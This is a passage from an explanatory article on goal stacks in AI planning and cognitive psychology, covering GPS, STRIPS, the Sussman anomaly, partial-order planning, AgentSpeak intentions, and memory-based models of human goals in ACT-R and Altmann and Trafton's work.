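# The goal stack in AI design, and whether motivation can put explicit goals on it

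## What is a goal stack, and what is the objection to it?

A goal stack is a store of goals in which an agent works only on the goal at the top. When that goal requires something else first, the agent adds a new goal above it. When the agent achieves or abandons the top goal, it removes that goal and returns to the one below. The idea comes from computer science, where a stack is an ordered collection that a program can change only at one end. Psychologists later borrowed it to describe how people keep track of what they are doing. Many informal arguments about what advanced AI systems would do also draw on it, because it suggests that such a system's ultimate goal is at the bottom of the stack. Critics doubt that whatever motivates an agent could put a goal there.

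### Pushing and popping

Programmers call adding a goal to the top "pushing" it and removing the top goal "popping" it. Altmann and Trafton (1999), in *Memory for Goals*, illustrate both operations with a trip to a conference. Getting to the conference means flying, and flying means taking a shuttle to the airport, so the traveller pushes the conference, then the airplane, then the shuttle. The traveller then pops them in reverse order as each is achieved. The stack appeals to people who study planning because it keeps the steps in the order the agent must carry them out, with no further bookkeeping.

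The next example has two agents with a more basic need. A person comes home hungry to an empty fridge and decides to eat at a noodle restaurant across town. A household robot has a low battery and a broken charging dock, so the nearest working charger is at a repair depot across town. If both kept their goals on a stack, the stacks might look like this just before they leave the house.

| Place on the stack | Hungry person | Household robot |
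|---|---|---|
| Top (newest) | have the bus card in hand | have the front door open |
| | be on the bus | be on the tram |
| | be at the noodle restaurant | be at the repair depot |
| Bottom (oldest) | have eaten a bowl of noodles | have a full battery |

The person finds the bus card, pops that goal and starts on the next one down. If the bus never comes, the person pops the bus goal as abandoned and pushes one about a taxi, leaving the restaurant goal underneath unchanged. The case is more awkward if a neighbour turns up with a pot of noodles, because the person can then achieve the bottom goal while three others are still on top of it. Soar, a computer framework for modelling human thinking, handles such cases with a broader version of popping. Altmann and Trafton note that it can remove any goal on the stack together with every newer one, so that subgoals are removed when they no longer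 serve a purpose.

A subgoal is a goal that an agent adopts because achieving it helps to achieve another. Everything above the bottom row of the table is a subgoal. Confusingly, many writers call the most general goal the "top-level goal", although it lies at the bottom of the stack.

### Explicit and implicit goals

The word "goal" has too many meanings to be very useful unless it is narrowed. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, part of a psychology textbook, defines a goal as the mental representation of a desired state. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (2013) defines it by function, as a cognitive state that coordinates an agent's behaviour even when circumstances change and plans need revising. It lists desire, drive, motivation and utility as related concepts and calls the relationships between the terms "linguistically troublesome". O'Reilly (2020), in *Unraveling the Mysteries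 of Motivation*, divides a goal state in the brain into three interacting parts: the outcome (such as food or company), the plan for reaching it, and an estimate of whether the outcome is worth what the plan requires.

The dispute about goal stacks concerns explicit goals. An explicit goal is a description of a state for the agent to bring about, which a reasoning process can read, compare with other goals and plan from. The household robot has one if its memory contains a record that amounts to "location: depot charger" and its planner consults that record. An implicit goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards although the system consults no representation of it. A cheaper robot might turn towards an infrared beacon whenever its voltage fell. On an ordinary day it would reach its charger just as reliably, although no line of its program would describe being there.

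Real machines have worked partly in this way. Hsiao and Roy (2005), in *A Habit System for an Interactive Robot*, describe a robot that responds automatically to its surroundings and its own state. They call the result a self-balancing mechanism "with implicit goals", which trades off the robot's physical needs against its interactions with people.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system keeps steering towards an outcome when circumstances change. It does not determine which sort of goal the system has. If someone moves the charger, the beacon-follower still finds it. A closed door will probably stop it, whereas a robot with a map and an explicit goal can work out another route. The distinction is harder to apply to brains. Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, discusses a definition of "optimizer" that requires an explicitly represented objective, and asks what, if anything,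 a human brain represents explicitly. O'Reilly's view gives a partial answer. He expects that people are usually aware of the goals they are actively pursuing, but not necessarily of the forces that made those goals active.

### Where the bottom goal comes from

Deliberation is reasoning that starts from an explicit goal and works out actions or subgoals that would achieve it. It accounts for every goal in the table except the two in the last row. A person can reason from "have eaten a bowl of noodles" to the restaurant, the bus and the bus card, but they must already have that first goal to start reasoning from it.

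The obvious source is a drive, such as the person's hunger or the robot's low battery. A drive is a standing need that varies in strength, and it does not describe a state to plan for. Hunger can be mild or severe, but it does not specify noodles, and a sandwich would end it just as well. Likewise, a battery reading of 12 per cent does not specify a depot.

*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015), a paper in theoretical neuroscience, draws the same contrast. It reports that most psychological theories link drives to basic bodily regulation and treat goals, such as dining in a restaurant, as more elaborate, but that the mechanism relating the two often remains unclear. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (2014) arranges drives and goals in a hierarchy, from the nutrients a body requires up to dinner in a specific restaurant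 or expertise in Byzantine culture, with the abstract goals growing out of the concrete needs. This is plausible for dinner, but less so for expertise in Byzantine culture, which has no obvious connection to the need for nutrients.

One might try to close the gap by adding a still lower goal, "not be hungry", and letting hunger put it on the stack. Deliberation could then do everything else, including choosing noodles. This works well for the robot, because "have a full battery" is almost a restatement of the battery reading. It is less clear that any such description exists for the person. Perhaps hunger simply makes food attractive, and people don't represent the absence of hunger as a state to plan for unless someone asks them about it.

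An agent's motivation system is the part that determines what matters to it and how strongly, through drives, rewards or evaluations. *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures* (2023) grades robots' motivation systems by how much they do. At level 0, the designer sets one goal and the system guides the robot towards it. At level 1, the designer sets several goals and the system chooses among them. At level 2, the system can also generate subgoals. At all three levels, a human wrote the bottom goal. From level 3 on, where the goals are no longer known in advance, the robot has to get its bottom goal from somewhere else.

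Research has concentrated on the other end of the stack. In *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011), Hawes observed that many theories and systems address how to achieve a goal, but far fewer address how and why a machine should generate goals. He separated the problem of encoding drives from those of generating particular goals from them in the current situation and selecting which goals to act on. The dispute about the bottom of the stack is mainly about how goals are generated from drives.

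### Four claims in one picture

An agent with a goal stack, as people usually imagine it, satisfies four claims.

1. Its goals are explicit.
2. They have a fixed order, with the newest on top.
3. Only the top goal controls what the agent does.
4. Something authoritative placed the bottom goal there.

A critic can reject any one of these and still accept others. Altmann and Trafton reject the fixed order. In their account, a person stores a goal like any other memory, must make an effort to retain it, and retrieves it with the help of cues from the environment, but the goals remain explicit. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, conceded a different weakness in 1967. Most programs that simulated human thinking at the time appeared to be driven by a single top-level goal, while almost all human activity serves several motives at once. The hungry person may cross town both for the noodles and to see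 a friend who works in the kitchen, and a single goal at the bottom of the stack represents those two motives badly.

The fourth claim matters most to anyone who wants to know what an agent ultimately pursues. The source of the bottom goal is authoritative in that the agent reasons about how to achieve that goal, not about whether to have it. The user who types a goal into a planning program is such a source. The claim fits naturally with the idea of a goal slot, a supposed single place where an agent stores its goal and where someone could read or replace it. A hungry person has no user to supply a goal, so on this picture motivation has to write the bottom goal itself.

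### The objection

The mechanism that motivates an agent is too simple to compose explicit goals, so it can influence deliberation only indirectly, by favouring some thoughts and plans over others. As a result, what the agent concludes by deliberating can differ from what it is motivated to do.

On this view, the thought of noodles occurs to a hungry person for some reason, perhaps a memory or a smell on the stairs. Hunger gives the thought a positive valence, a signal that marks a thought, plan or situation as good or bad without saying what the goal is. The thought therefore persists, and the person starts to think about buses, without hunger ever adding "have eaten a bowl of noodles" to a list of goals.

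Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, defends a theory of the brain that can supply the "too simple" part of the objection. He holds that innate drives act as a reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He also holds that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come from this function directly or indirectly. An AI built on the same lines would have a slot for a reward function in its source code, but programmers would fill that slot with a rule for scoring, which does not by itself give the AI a goal.

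The chemical states that underlie drives and emotions outlast the electrical signals that control fine movement. In *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, Bryson (2008) argues that this persistence helps to stop an animal from dithering between high-level goals. Hormones are another example of something that can influence which goal an animal pursues without containing a description of that goal.

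The objection's two inferences, marked by "therefore" and "so", are both open to doubt. A mechanism that is too simple to compose a goal may still be able to trigger one that somebody else composed. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* presents a robot architecture that generates goals in response to changes in its drives, and a designer can write a rule that connects a low battery to a ready-made goal about charging. Whether evolution could have connected hunger to a ready-made goal about restaurants is a separate question. The last step also needs more support, because indirect influence can be strong. If hunger made every thought that did not lead to food unbearable, the person would end up planning for food about as surely as if someone had pushed the goal onto a stack. How far motivation and deliberation diverge therefore depends on the strength of the influence, which the mechanism's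 simplicity does not determine.

### Two links that can be loose

Coupling is how strongly motivation determines the explicit goals used in deliberation, and how strongly those goals determine action. It is loose when either link often fails.

The link from motivation to explicit goals fails when the person is hungry but goes on planning a holiday, or when the robot's battery is nearly flat but its planner is still working on the vacuuming. It can also fail when a goal arises without the need or outlives it. The 2015 paper on active inference points out that the goal of going to a fancy restaurant can set off a search for restaurants in someone who is not hungry. A person who eats a sandwich at the bus stop may well ride on to the noodle restaurant anyway. According to O'Reilly, people pursuing a goal develop a kind of tunnel vision, sometimes neglect other important needs, and find it hard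 to stop even when they no longer value the outcome much.

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that such persistence is useful because it saves mental effort, protects a goal from interference, and supports motivation when no immediate reward is in sight. If they are right about motivation, explicit goals influence it as well as being influenced by it.

The link from explicit goals to action fails when the person has chosen the noodle restaurant and still means to go, but buys a pastry from the bakery beside the bus stop. In the robot, an automatic habit might take control of the wheels halfway to the depot. O'Reilly places procrastination earlier, in the choice of goals, though it looks like the same kind of failure. He argues that the brain is cautious about which goal to take up because an engaged goal is so hard to drop, so the person chooses something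 quicker and more pleasant over the overdue paper.

If a robot's explicit goals reliably control its actions, an observer who can read those goals can predict where the robot will go, but may misjudge what it needs if its motivation doesn't reliably determine the goals. If the goals don't reliably control its actions, the observer can read them accurately and still be wrong about the robot's next move.

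Both links exist whether or not the agent has a stack. Altmann and Trafton reject the stack but keep explicit goals, which leaves open how the first goal got into memory. One can also keep the stack and deny that motivation adds goals to it. Deliberation might propose the noodle restaurant and itself push the goal onto the stack, while hunger only makes the proposal attractive enough not to be rejected. Similarly, the stack of a household robot that takes all its orders from its owner may work perfectly even though no drive has ever added a goal to it.

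## How does a planning program use a goal stack, and where does it fail?

Programs that stack their goals descend from the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957. They wanted a program that could handle many kinds of problems, and they also used it to explore how people solve problems. This second use is one reason goal stacks later appeared in models of human thought.

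### Means-ends analysis

GPS works by means-ends analysis. It compares the current situation with the goal situation, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operator (an action or rule that turns one situation into another) that reduces that sort of difference. If it cannot apply the operator yet, it adopts a subgoal of reaching a situation in which it can, and works on that subgoal in the same way. For the household robot, the difference is its distance from the depot, and taking the tram is an operator that reduces it. The robot can only board the tram at the tram stop, so being at the stop becomes a subgoal.

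*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes how one version of GPS handled goals. It had three types of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. Each goal was a data structure occupying 100 to 150 words of memory, so the goals were explicit in the strictest sense. GPS arranged them in a tree and worked on one at a time, then moved down to a new subgoal or back up to the goal above. The goals on the path from the current one to the original problem therefore behaved like a stack, although GPS also kept a record of other branches.

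Newell's example is the logic problem of turning "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". *General Problem Solver*, an online summary of the program GPS, prints a numbered trace of the same problem. The solution takes three rewriting steps, but the trace lists sixteen goals. In the last step, which is typical, GPS has "(P or Q) and R" and sets the goal of transforming it into the target, then of reducing the difference on the left side, then of applying the rule that swaps the two halves of an "or". Earlier in the trace, GPS drops one goal because it is no easier than another it has already set.

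### STRIPS and the goal-stack procedure

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) adapted means-ends analysis for a robot that had to find its way between rooms and rearrange boxes. The program, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, described the world as a set of logical statements, such as "box B is at location b", and each operator by its preconditions and the statements it adds and deletes. For example, the operator for pushing a box from one place to another requires both the robot and the box to be at the first place. It deletes the two statements that they are there and adds statements that they are at the second.

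The 1971 paper describes a "goal list" where later textbooks have a stack. The original goal is last on the list, and STRIPS adds each new subgoal at the front. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), an earlier technical note with the same title, explains that the program pursues each subgoal so that it can apply an operator that helps with the next goal on the list. When the robot had to gather three boxes, the list grew to three goals: the robot is somewhere it can set off from, the robot is beside the second box, and all the boxes are together. The program then removed goals from the front of the list as it achieved them.

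STRIPS kept many such lists. Its search tree paired each possible state of the world with a list of remaining goals, and the program chose which pair to develop next. Textbooks usually reduce this to a procedure with a single stack, which holds goals and also actions that are waiting for their preconditions. In the version that Dyer, in *Planning*, sets out for a university course, the program begins by pushing the whole goal. It then pops the top item again and again, and what it does next depends on the item:

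- If the item is a conjunction (several goals joined by "and") that isn't true yet, the program pushes it back, chooses an order for its parts and pushes each part on top.
- If the item is a single goal that isn't true yet, the program chooses an action that would make it true, pushes that action, and pushes the action's preconditions above it.
- If the item is a goal that is already true, the program leaves it off the stack and goes on to the next item.
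- If the item is an action, the program applies it to its model of the world.

The program pushes the conjunction back onto the stack so that it can check all the parts together at the end, since work on one part can undo another. When the stack is empty, the plan is the sequence of actions the program has applied. The robot has not moved yet. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish operators, which the program applies to a model while planning, from the routines that later drive the robot.

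### A two-move problem

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The only action is to move a clear block onto the table or onto another clear block. Each row below shows one pop and any pushes that follow from it. "Tower" is short for the conjunction "A on B and B on C".

| Item popped | What the program does | Stack afterwards, top first |
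|---|---|---|
| (start) | pushes the whole goal | tower |
| tower | not true, so pushes it back, then "A on B", then "B on C" | B on C; A on B; tower |
| B on C | not true, so pushes the move, then its preconditions | B and C clear; move B onto C; A on B; tower |
| B and C clear | already true, so pushes nothing | move B onto C; A on B; tower |
| move B onto C | applies the move | A on B; tower |
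| A on B | not true, so pushes the move, then its preconditions | A and B clear; move A onto B; tower |
| A and B clear | already true, so pushes nothing | move A onto B; tower |
| move A onto B | applies the move | tower |
| tower | true, so pushes nothing | (empty) |

In the second row, the program happened to put "B on C" on top of the stack, but nothing in the procedure favours that better order. If "A on B" had been on top, the program would have moved A onto B, returned A to the table to clear B, moved B onto C, and then moved A onto B again. Lecture slides from UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) print both plans. Counting picking up and putting down as separate actions, the better plan takes four actions and the other takes eight.

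STRIPS produced a wasteful plan of this kind. One of its three test problems was to turn on a light switch high on a wall, which the robot could do only while standing on a box next to the switch. In the program's plan, the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The first climb on and off is pointless, because the plan achieves "on a box" before "the box is next to the switch" and must undo the first goal to achieve the second. In this case, reversing the order of the two goals would have avoided the wasted steps. Fikes and Nilsson called the plan "interesting but non-optimal" and blamed their search heuristics, which tended to follow one line of work deeply before trying others.

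### The Sussman anomaly

In the next problem, no order of the subgoals is good enough. The goal is the same tower, but C starts on top of A, and B starts on the table by itself.

The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. A and B each have to move because neither starts where it should end, and C has to move because A cannot move while C is on it.

Now suppose that the program finishes one goal before starting on the other, and goes through both again in the same order if either turns out to be false at the end. Its plans look like this:

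| Move | Best plan | "A on B" first | "B on C" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | C to the table | B onto C |
| 2 | B onto C | A onto B | B to the table |
| 3 | A onto B | A to the table | C to the table |
| 4 | | B onto C | A onto B |
| 5 | | A onto B | A to the table |
| 6 | | | B onto C |
| 7 | | | A onto B |

If the program starts with "A on B", it achieves that goal in two moves, but then has to take A off B so that it can move B, and it finishes in five moves. If it starts with "B on C", it achieves that goal in one move, but leaves A under two blocks. It needs three more moves to get A onto B, which takes B off C again, and it finishes in seven moves.

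Whether the program finishes depends on what it does when the final check fails. Dyer's version tries each order of the goals once. Followed literally, it still finds the five-move plan, but if it starts with "B on C" it stops after six moves, one short of the tower. University of Northern Iowa's *An Introduction to Planning* gives a stricter version, which reports failure the first time it returns to a conjunction and finds it still false. That happens after four moves, whichever goal came first. Without some such limit, the program would never stop on an impossible problem. UMBC's slides give the example of two goals, A on B and B on A. Either is easy to achieve alone, so the program could alternate between them forever.

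### What failed

Gerald Sussman discussed the problem in his 1973 doctoral dissertation, as Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) recounts. The dissertation, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, presents HACKER, a program that wrote procedures for solving problems and improved with practice. HACKER's plans could violate the assumption that a planner can achieve several subgoals independently, which lecture notes from Hampshire College call the "linear plan theory". HACKER treated violations as bugs to classify and patch. In one type of bug, a step needed for one goal undoes another that the plan has already achieved. The third move of the five-move plan has this bug, because freeing B takes A off it.

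Changing the order cannot be enough, because the best plan switches between the two goals. Its first move frees A, which is a step towards "A on B". Its second move is for "B on C", and its third is for "A on B" again. A stack does not let the program leave one goal half done, finish the other and come back, because the program cannot reach the lower goal until it has popped everything above it.

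The original STRIPS would also have missed the three-move plan, even though it did not split the conjunction into parts as the textbook procedure does. It applied an operator as soon as the operator's preconditions were true. It would have moved C only to free A, and would then have immediately moved A onto B, before B was on C.

The anomaly is evidence against two parts of the popular picture of a goal stack: that goals have a fixed order, and that only the top one controls what happens next. It is not evidence against explicit goals, because "A on B" and "B on C" both accurately describe what the program should bring about, and the best plan achieves both.

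### Planning without a fixed order

Partial-order planning keeps the explicit goals but drops the fixed order. The planner builds an incomplete plan and improves it, ordering two actions only when there is a reason to. NOAH, an early program of this kind by Earl Sacerdoti, put off decisions about order as long as possible. Hauskrecht's lecture slides list the changes such a planner can make: add an action that satisfies an unmet condition, link an action to the condition it satisfies, or order two actions.

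The planner might solve the Sussman anomaly as follows. It adds a move of A onto B and a move of B onto C, one for each goal, without specifying which comes first. A is not clear, so it adds a move of C to the table, which must come before the move of A. It then looks for actions that would undo each other's preconditions. A block must be clear in order to move. Moving A onto B would cover B, so B must move before A. Moving B onto C would cover C, so C must move before B. Only one order is left, which is the three-move plan, and the planner has found it without having to decide which goal to finish first.

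*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2010), a standard textbook, describes planners that still assume goals are independent, but only to estimate how far away a solution is. They estimate the number of steps each goal needs and add these up, as if the goals did not affect one another. The sum can be wrong. If someone has a cake and wants both to have eaten a cake and to have one, the estimate is one step, but the true answer is two: eat the cake, then bake another. Even so, the estimate works well on problems whose parts are mostly separate, and a bad estimate makes the planner search longer, whereas a bad order on a goal stack can spoil the plan. The textbook lists three leading approaches in 2010: search guided by such estimates, translation of the whole problem into a logic puzzle, and search through a graph that records which conditions conflict. None of them requires the planner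 to complete the goals one by one.

### Several stacks at once

Stacks partly returned in belief-desire-intention agents, programs that their designers describe in terms of what the agent believes, what it wants to achieve, and what it has committed itself to doing. AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is a well-known programming language for writing them. Its agents usually use a library of plans that the programmer writes, instead of working out plans from scratch. Each plan specifies an event that triggers it, the beliefs under which it applies, and a series of steps, which may be actions or subgoals.

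When an external event occurs, the agent chooses a matching plan and starts a new intention, which is a stack with that plan at the bottom. If the plan reaches a subgoal, the agent pushes a plan for it onto the same stack, and the plan underneath waits until the new one finishes. An agent can have several intentions, and on each cycle it selects one and carries out the next step of the plan on top. The household robot could have one stack for getting to the repair depot and another for telling its owner that the laundry is done, and could send the message while waiting for the tram.

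These stacks also differ from the one in the blocks problem in that they hold plans rather than descriptions of states. In basic AgentSpeak, a subgoal counts as achieved when its plan has run to the end, even if the state it names has not come about. The subgoal's name serves mainly to select a plan, so the goal is explicit in a weaker sense than a formula that STRIPS could test against its model of the world. Some other agent languages keep the description of the state and drop a goal only when the agent believes that state has come about.

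Having several stacks also loosens the restriction that caused the Sussman anomaly, because the agent can switch between half-finished goals. But it still needs a way to decide when to switch. For example, an agent might have one intention for "A on B" and another for "B on C", and take one move from each in turn. If it starts with the first, it moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, which is the best plan. If it starts with the second, it moves B onto C, and its other plan then cannot move C out of the way without disturbing B.

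### Who supplies the first goal

GPS had a separate part called the Experimenter, which presented the core of the program with its problems. Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver* describes the same division, in which a person gives the system a problem with a goal and the system solves it. A STRIPS problem consisted of the initial state of the world, the available operators and a goal. The goal-stack procedure receives its goal as input and pushes it onto the stack first, and a partial-order planner likewise starts from conditions that someone has already written down.

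All these programs produce their own subgoals, but every subgoal serves a goal that came from outside the program. AgentSpeak is a slightly less clear case, because an agent can adopt a new goal in response to an event that no user typed in, such as a low battery. Even then, the programmer wrote the plan that responds to the event.

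## Do people keep their goals on a stack?

Psychologists who adopted means-ends analysis from programs like GPS as a theory of how people think usually adopted the goal stack too. Whether people have such a stack is a question of both storage and control. A goal they set aside would have to stay in its place until they need it again, and their current goal would have to determine what they do next, as the top goal on a stack does, but it may not.

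### Two architectures with a stack

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that implements a general theory of the mind, and researchers use it to build models of particular tasks. Two of the best-known architectures had goal stacks.

In ACT-R (short for "adaptive control of thought–rational"), knowledge consists of facts in memory and rules that respond to them. In the 1998 version, which John Anderson and Christian Lebiere described in *The Atomic Components of Thought*, facts fade with disuse but goals on the stack do not. When a rule pops the current goal, the next one in order is always available. In a passage that Altmann and Trafton quote, Anderson and Lebiere confessed to "not being particularly sanguine" about this assumption. They had not stressed it because most of the tasks they modelled needed only a few levels of goals.

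Soar, which Allen Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, creates its subgoals automatically. It chooses one operator after another, but sometimes its knowledge doesn't settle the choice, because there is no candidate operator or because several look equally good. This is called an impasse, and Soar responds by adding a subgoal of resolving it. If two trams go to the repair depot and there is no reason to prefer either, a household robot running Soar would get the subgoal of deciding between them, and might compare timetables. Another impasse during the comparison would add another subgoal on top. Goals on Soar's stack also don't fade. The stack is part of working memory, and an item is either in working memory or not, so every goal on the stack is always available.

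The impasse mechanism is very simple and creates explicit subgoals, but the only subgoal it can create is "settle this choice", and there is no choice to settle unless the program is already pursuing something. It therefore isn't a clear counterexample to the view that simple mechanisms can't create explicit goals.

Altmann and Trafton argue that the stack entered psychology as a convenience. Early researchers wanted to explain the order in which people take the steps of a complex task, so they reasonably assumed that people could remember the goals they had set aside, and left the workings of memory for later. Other psychologists then cited the assumption as if it were a finding. One group studying why people remember their intentions so well ruled out rehearsal as the explanation, partly because goals in an earlier version of ACT-R needed no rehearsal.

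### A puzzle that suits a stack

Much of the evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi. Discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the tower to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Suppose there are four discs, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 4, on peg A, and the tower must move to peg C. To move disc 4 to C, the player must first move disc 3 out of the way to B. That requires moving disc 2 to C, which requires moving disc 1 to B. Only disc 1 is free, so the player has set four goals to make one move. After moving disc 1 and then disc 2, the player needs the goal "disc 3 to B" again. On a stack, that goal would now be on top, but a person set it some five to ten seconds ago and has been thinking about other discs since.

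Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere timed people on this puzzle in the early 1990s, after giving them a hint to deal with the larger discs first. On four-disc problems that players solved without a wasted move, they paused for 9.7 seconds before the first move, 6.6 before the ninth and 5.4 before the thirteenth. Before each of the other moves they took between two and about three seconds. The three long pauses come where the player has to plan for a new largest disc, and so set four goals the first time, then three, then two. That works out at about 2.4 seconds per goal, and Altmann and Trafton get the same figure for five discs. This pattern is good evidence that the players had explicit goals, because there would be no obvious reason for the pauses to shrink in this way if players had merely tended towards the solution without representing the steps.

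It is weaker evidence that people generally think this way. Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere acknowledge that the right instructions can more or less guarantee that people use a hierarchy of goals on this puzzle, and that a suspicious reader might attribute the behaviour to the logic of the puzzle.

### Why ACT-R gave up its stack

Popping a goal off a stack exposes the one underneath, however long that goal has been there. *Interrupting Problem Solving*, a study of people who had to break off a puzzle, notes that under ACT-R, people should therefore resume a suspended goal instantly and without errors.

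Anderson and Scott Douglass tested this in 2001 with 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems. Hodgetts and Jones summarise the results in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006). Players were slower on moves where they had to retrieve a goal, and the longer ago they had set it, the slower they were and the more likely they were to have forgotten it. Facts in memory behave the same way, and Anderson and Douglass reproduced the data with a model that treated goals as facts. They concluded that the mind needs no separate goal stack, whether perfect or fallible.

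ACT-R itself changed in version 5.0, which Anderson, Bothell and colleagues described in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004). Its goal module has a buffer that holds only the current goal, so a model has to retrieve any waiting goals from memory like anything else. One current goal may not be enough, because people can drive and hold a conversation at the same time. A later extension of ACT-R, called threaded cognition, therefore allows several goals to be active at once.

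Anderson and Douglass kept one feature of the stack in their model, a pointer from each subgoal to the goal it serves. The older goal can fade until the player can't retrieve it, but the player can never retrieve a wrong goal instead. Altmann and Trafton removed the pointer as well.

### Goals as ordinary memories

In Altmann and Trafton's model, every goal in memory has a level of activation, and whichever goal is most active when the person consults memory directs what they do. The activation of a goal, *m*, is

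*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

where ln is the natural logarithm, *n* is how many times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is how long ago they formed it. The model assumes that a person can call a goal to mind once every tenth of a second, so *T* is in tenths of a second.

Suppose the hungry person spends a second and a half fixing the goal of catching the bus. Then *n* and *T* are both 15, and the activation is ln(15 / 3.87), or 1.35. For the next seven seconds they think about something else. *T* rises to 85 while *n* stays at 15, and the activation falls to ln(15 / 9.22), or 0.49. Then they notice they don't have their bus card, and spend a second and a half on the goal of finding it. That goal reaches 1.35, while the bus goal has fallen to 0.41. The newest goal is in control, as it would be on a stack, but only because its activation is higher. Activation also fluctuates at random,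 so an older goal will occasionally have the higher activation and take control.

One might expect people to protect themselves by fixing each goal more firmly. The trouble is that a firmly fixed goal gets in the way of later ones. Altmann and Trafton estimate that players of the Tower of Hanoi set a new goal about every seven seconds. If the players fix every goal for the same length of time, the model's equations give these values:

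| Time spent fixing each goal | Peak activation of the new goal | Expected activation of the strongest old goal | Time until the new goal is too weak to retrieve without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.80 | −0.39 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.35 | 0.71 | 22.5 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1.70 | 1.40 | 90 seconds |

A player who spends half a second on each goal loses track of the current one well before the next arrives. With three seconds, the current goal lasts, but its lead over the strongest old goal shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3, so random fluctuation will often bring up the wrong one. Altmann and Trafton conclude that one to two seconds is about right. Players take 2.4 seconds, which is consistent with this because they also need time to work out the next subgoal.

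A goal that someone has set aside can't become the most active again without a cue. The cue is something in the person's surroundings or thoughts that they associated with the goal before setting it aside, and noticing it raises the goal's activation. In the Tower of Hanoi, the discs can act as cues. Moving a small disc usually uncovers the next one that the player should think about, and seeing that disc brings back the goal for it. The order that theorists had attributed to a stack in the player's head is largely present in the arrangement of the discs on the pegs. Likewise, the hungry person may forget about the bus while hunting for the card, then remember it when they find the card.

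Altmann and Trafton showed that a simulation that uses the discs as cues can behave like the players, but they had no direct evidence that the players used the discs this way. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (2023) has since applied the idea to errands, where a person intends to do something later and something they see has to remind them.

Interruptions test this more directly. Hodgetts and Jones used the Tower of London, a similar puzzle with coloured discs of equal size. In their first experiment, they interrupted people halfway through a six-move solution and asked them to fill in a mood checklist. People took longer to make their next move after an interruption, and the delay was greater when the interruption was longer or more complex. Altmann and Trafton's model predicts the effect of complexity, because goals compete in that model and a complex interruption adds more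 goals. Anderson and Douglass's model doesn't predict it, because its goals fade but do not compete.

The evidence for an effect of delay alone is weaker. Hodgetts and Jones cite a 1989 experiment in which neither 30-second interruptions nor interruptions of nearly three minutes disrupted people's work on a computerised shopping task, as long as the interrupting task was easy. They also cite research on remembered errands that found no effect of delay.

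### Errors that a stack would not make

Anderson and Lebiere's stack model and Altmann and Trafton's model fit the timings on the Tower of Hanoi about equally well, but they differ on mistakes. The table gives the average number of moves that people and each model took to solve the puzzle.

| | Four discs | Five discs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible moves | 15 | 31 |
| Stack model | 15 | 31 |
| Altmann and Trafton's model | 17.7 | 50.6 |
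| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The stack model never makes a wrong move, but Altmann and Trafton's model does, and its error rates come within 10 per cent of the human figures. These rates are real predictions, because Altmann and Trafton adjusted the model only to fit the timings. In their model, as in people, five discs are disproportionately harder than four, because the longer problem relies more on memory. When they disabled the model's ability to retrieve old goals, so that it had to plan afresh each time, it explained only 52 per cent of the variation in the five-disc timings, down from 95.

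Mistakes that people tend to make at a particular step are harder for a defender of the stack to explain than random mistakes, which can be explained by adding a source of random error. For example, someone photocopies a letter and leaves the original in the machine, or takes cash from an ATM and leaves the card. Psychologists call these postcompletion errors because the forgotten step comes after the main goal is achieved. Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair, who modelled them in 1997, noted that people usually remember such steps but forget them more often than chance would explain.

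It is hard to explain with a stack why people leave the original behind only some of the time. If the goal at the bottom is "have a copy of the letter", the program will pop it as soon as the copy exists and leave the original behind every time. If the goal is "have the copy and the original", the program will never leave it behind. In Byrne and Bovair's model, the main goal keeps the remaining steps active in memory while it is active itself. Once the person has the copy, the last step loses that support, and the person may forget it.

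In Altmann and Trafton's interpretation, the main goal has stopped working as a cue. Their model implies that people would normally make the error unless something else reminded them of the last step. With practice, for example, the step just before it may become a reminder.

People also choose goals in the wrong order for a stack. Kurt VanLehn and colleagues found in 1989 that when a task doesn't force people to return to the most recent goal first, the order they choose is highly idiosyncratic.

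Some findings suggest that goals have a special status in memory. People remember a list of actions better if they expect to carry them out than if they expect to watch someone else do so. Altmann and Trafton reply that participants in the best-known experiment had two seconds to rehearse the actions, which in their model is enough to improve recall. They predict that the advantage will shrink if experimenters remove those two seconds. They have no such answer to a second finding, that people are slower to return to a task they have just left than to one they left earlier. This doesn't fit their model, in which a more recent goal should be easier to recover, and a stack doesn't explain it either.

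### From intention to action

A person can remember a goal and still not act on it. The obvious way to measure how often this happens is to compare what people say they intend with what they later do, but the results are hard to interpret. Someone who always takes the bus to work will say they intend to take it tomorrow and then take it, but habit may explain both.

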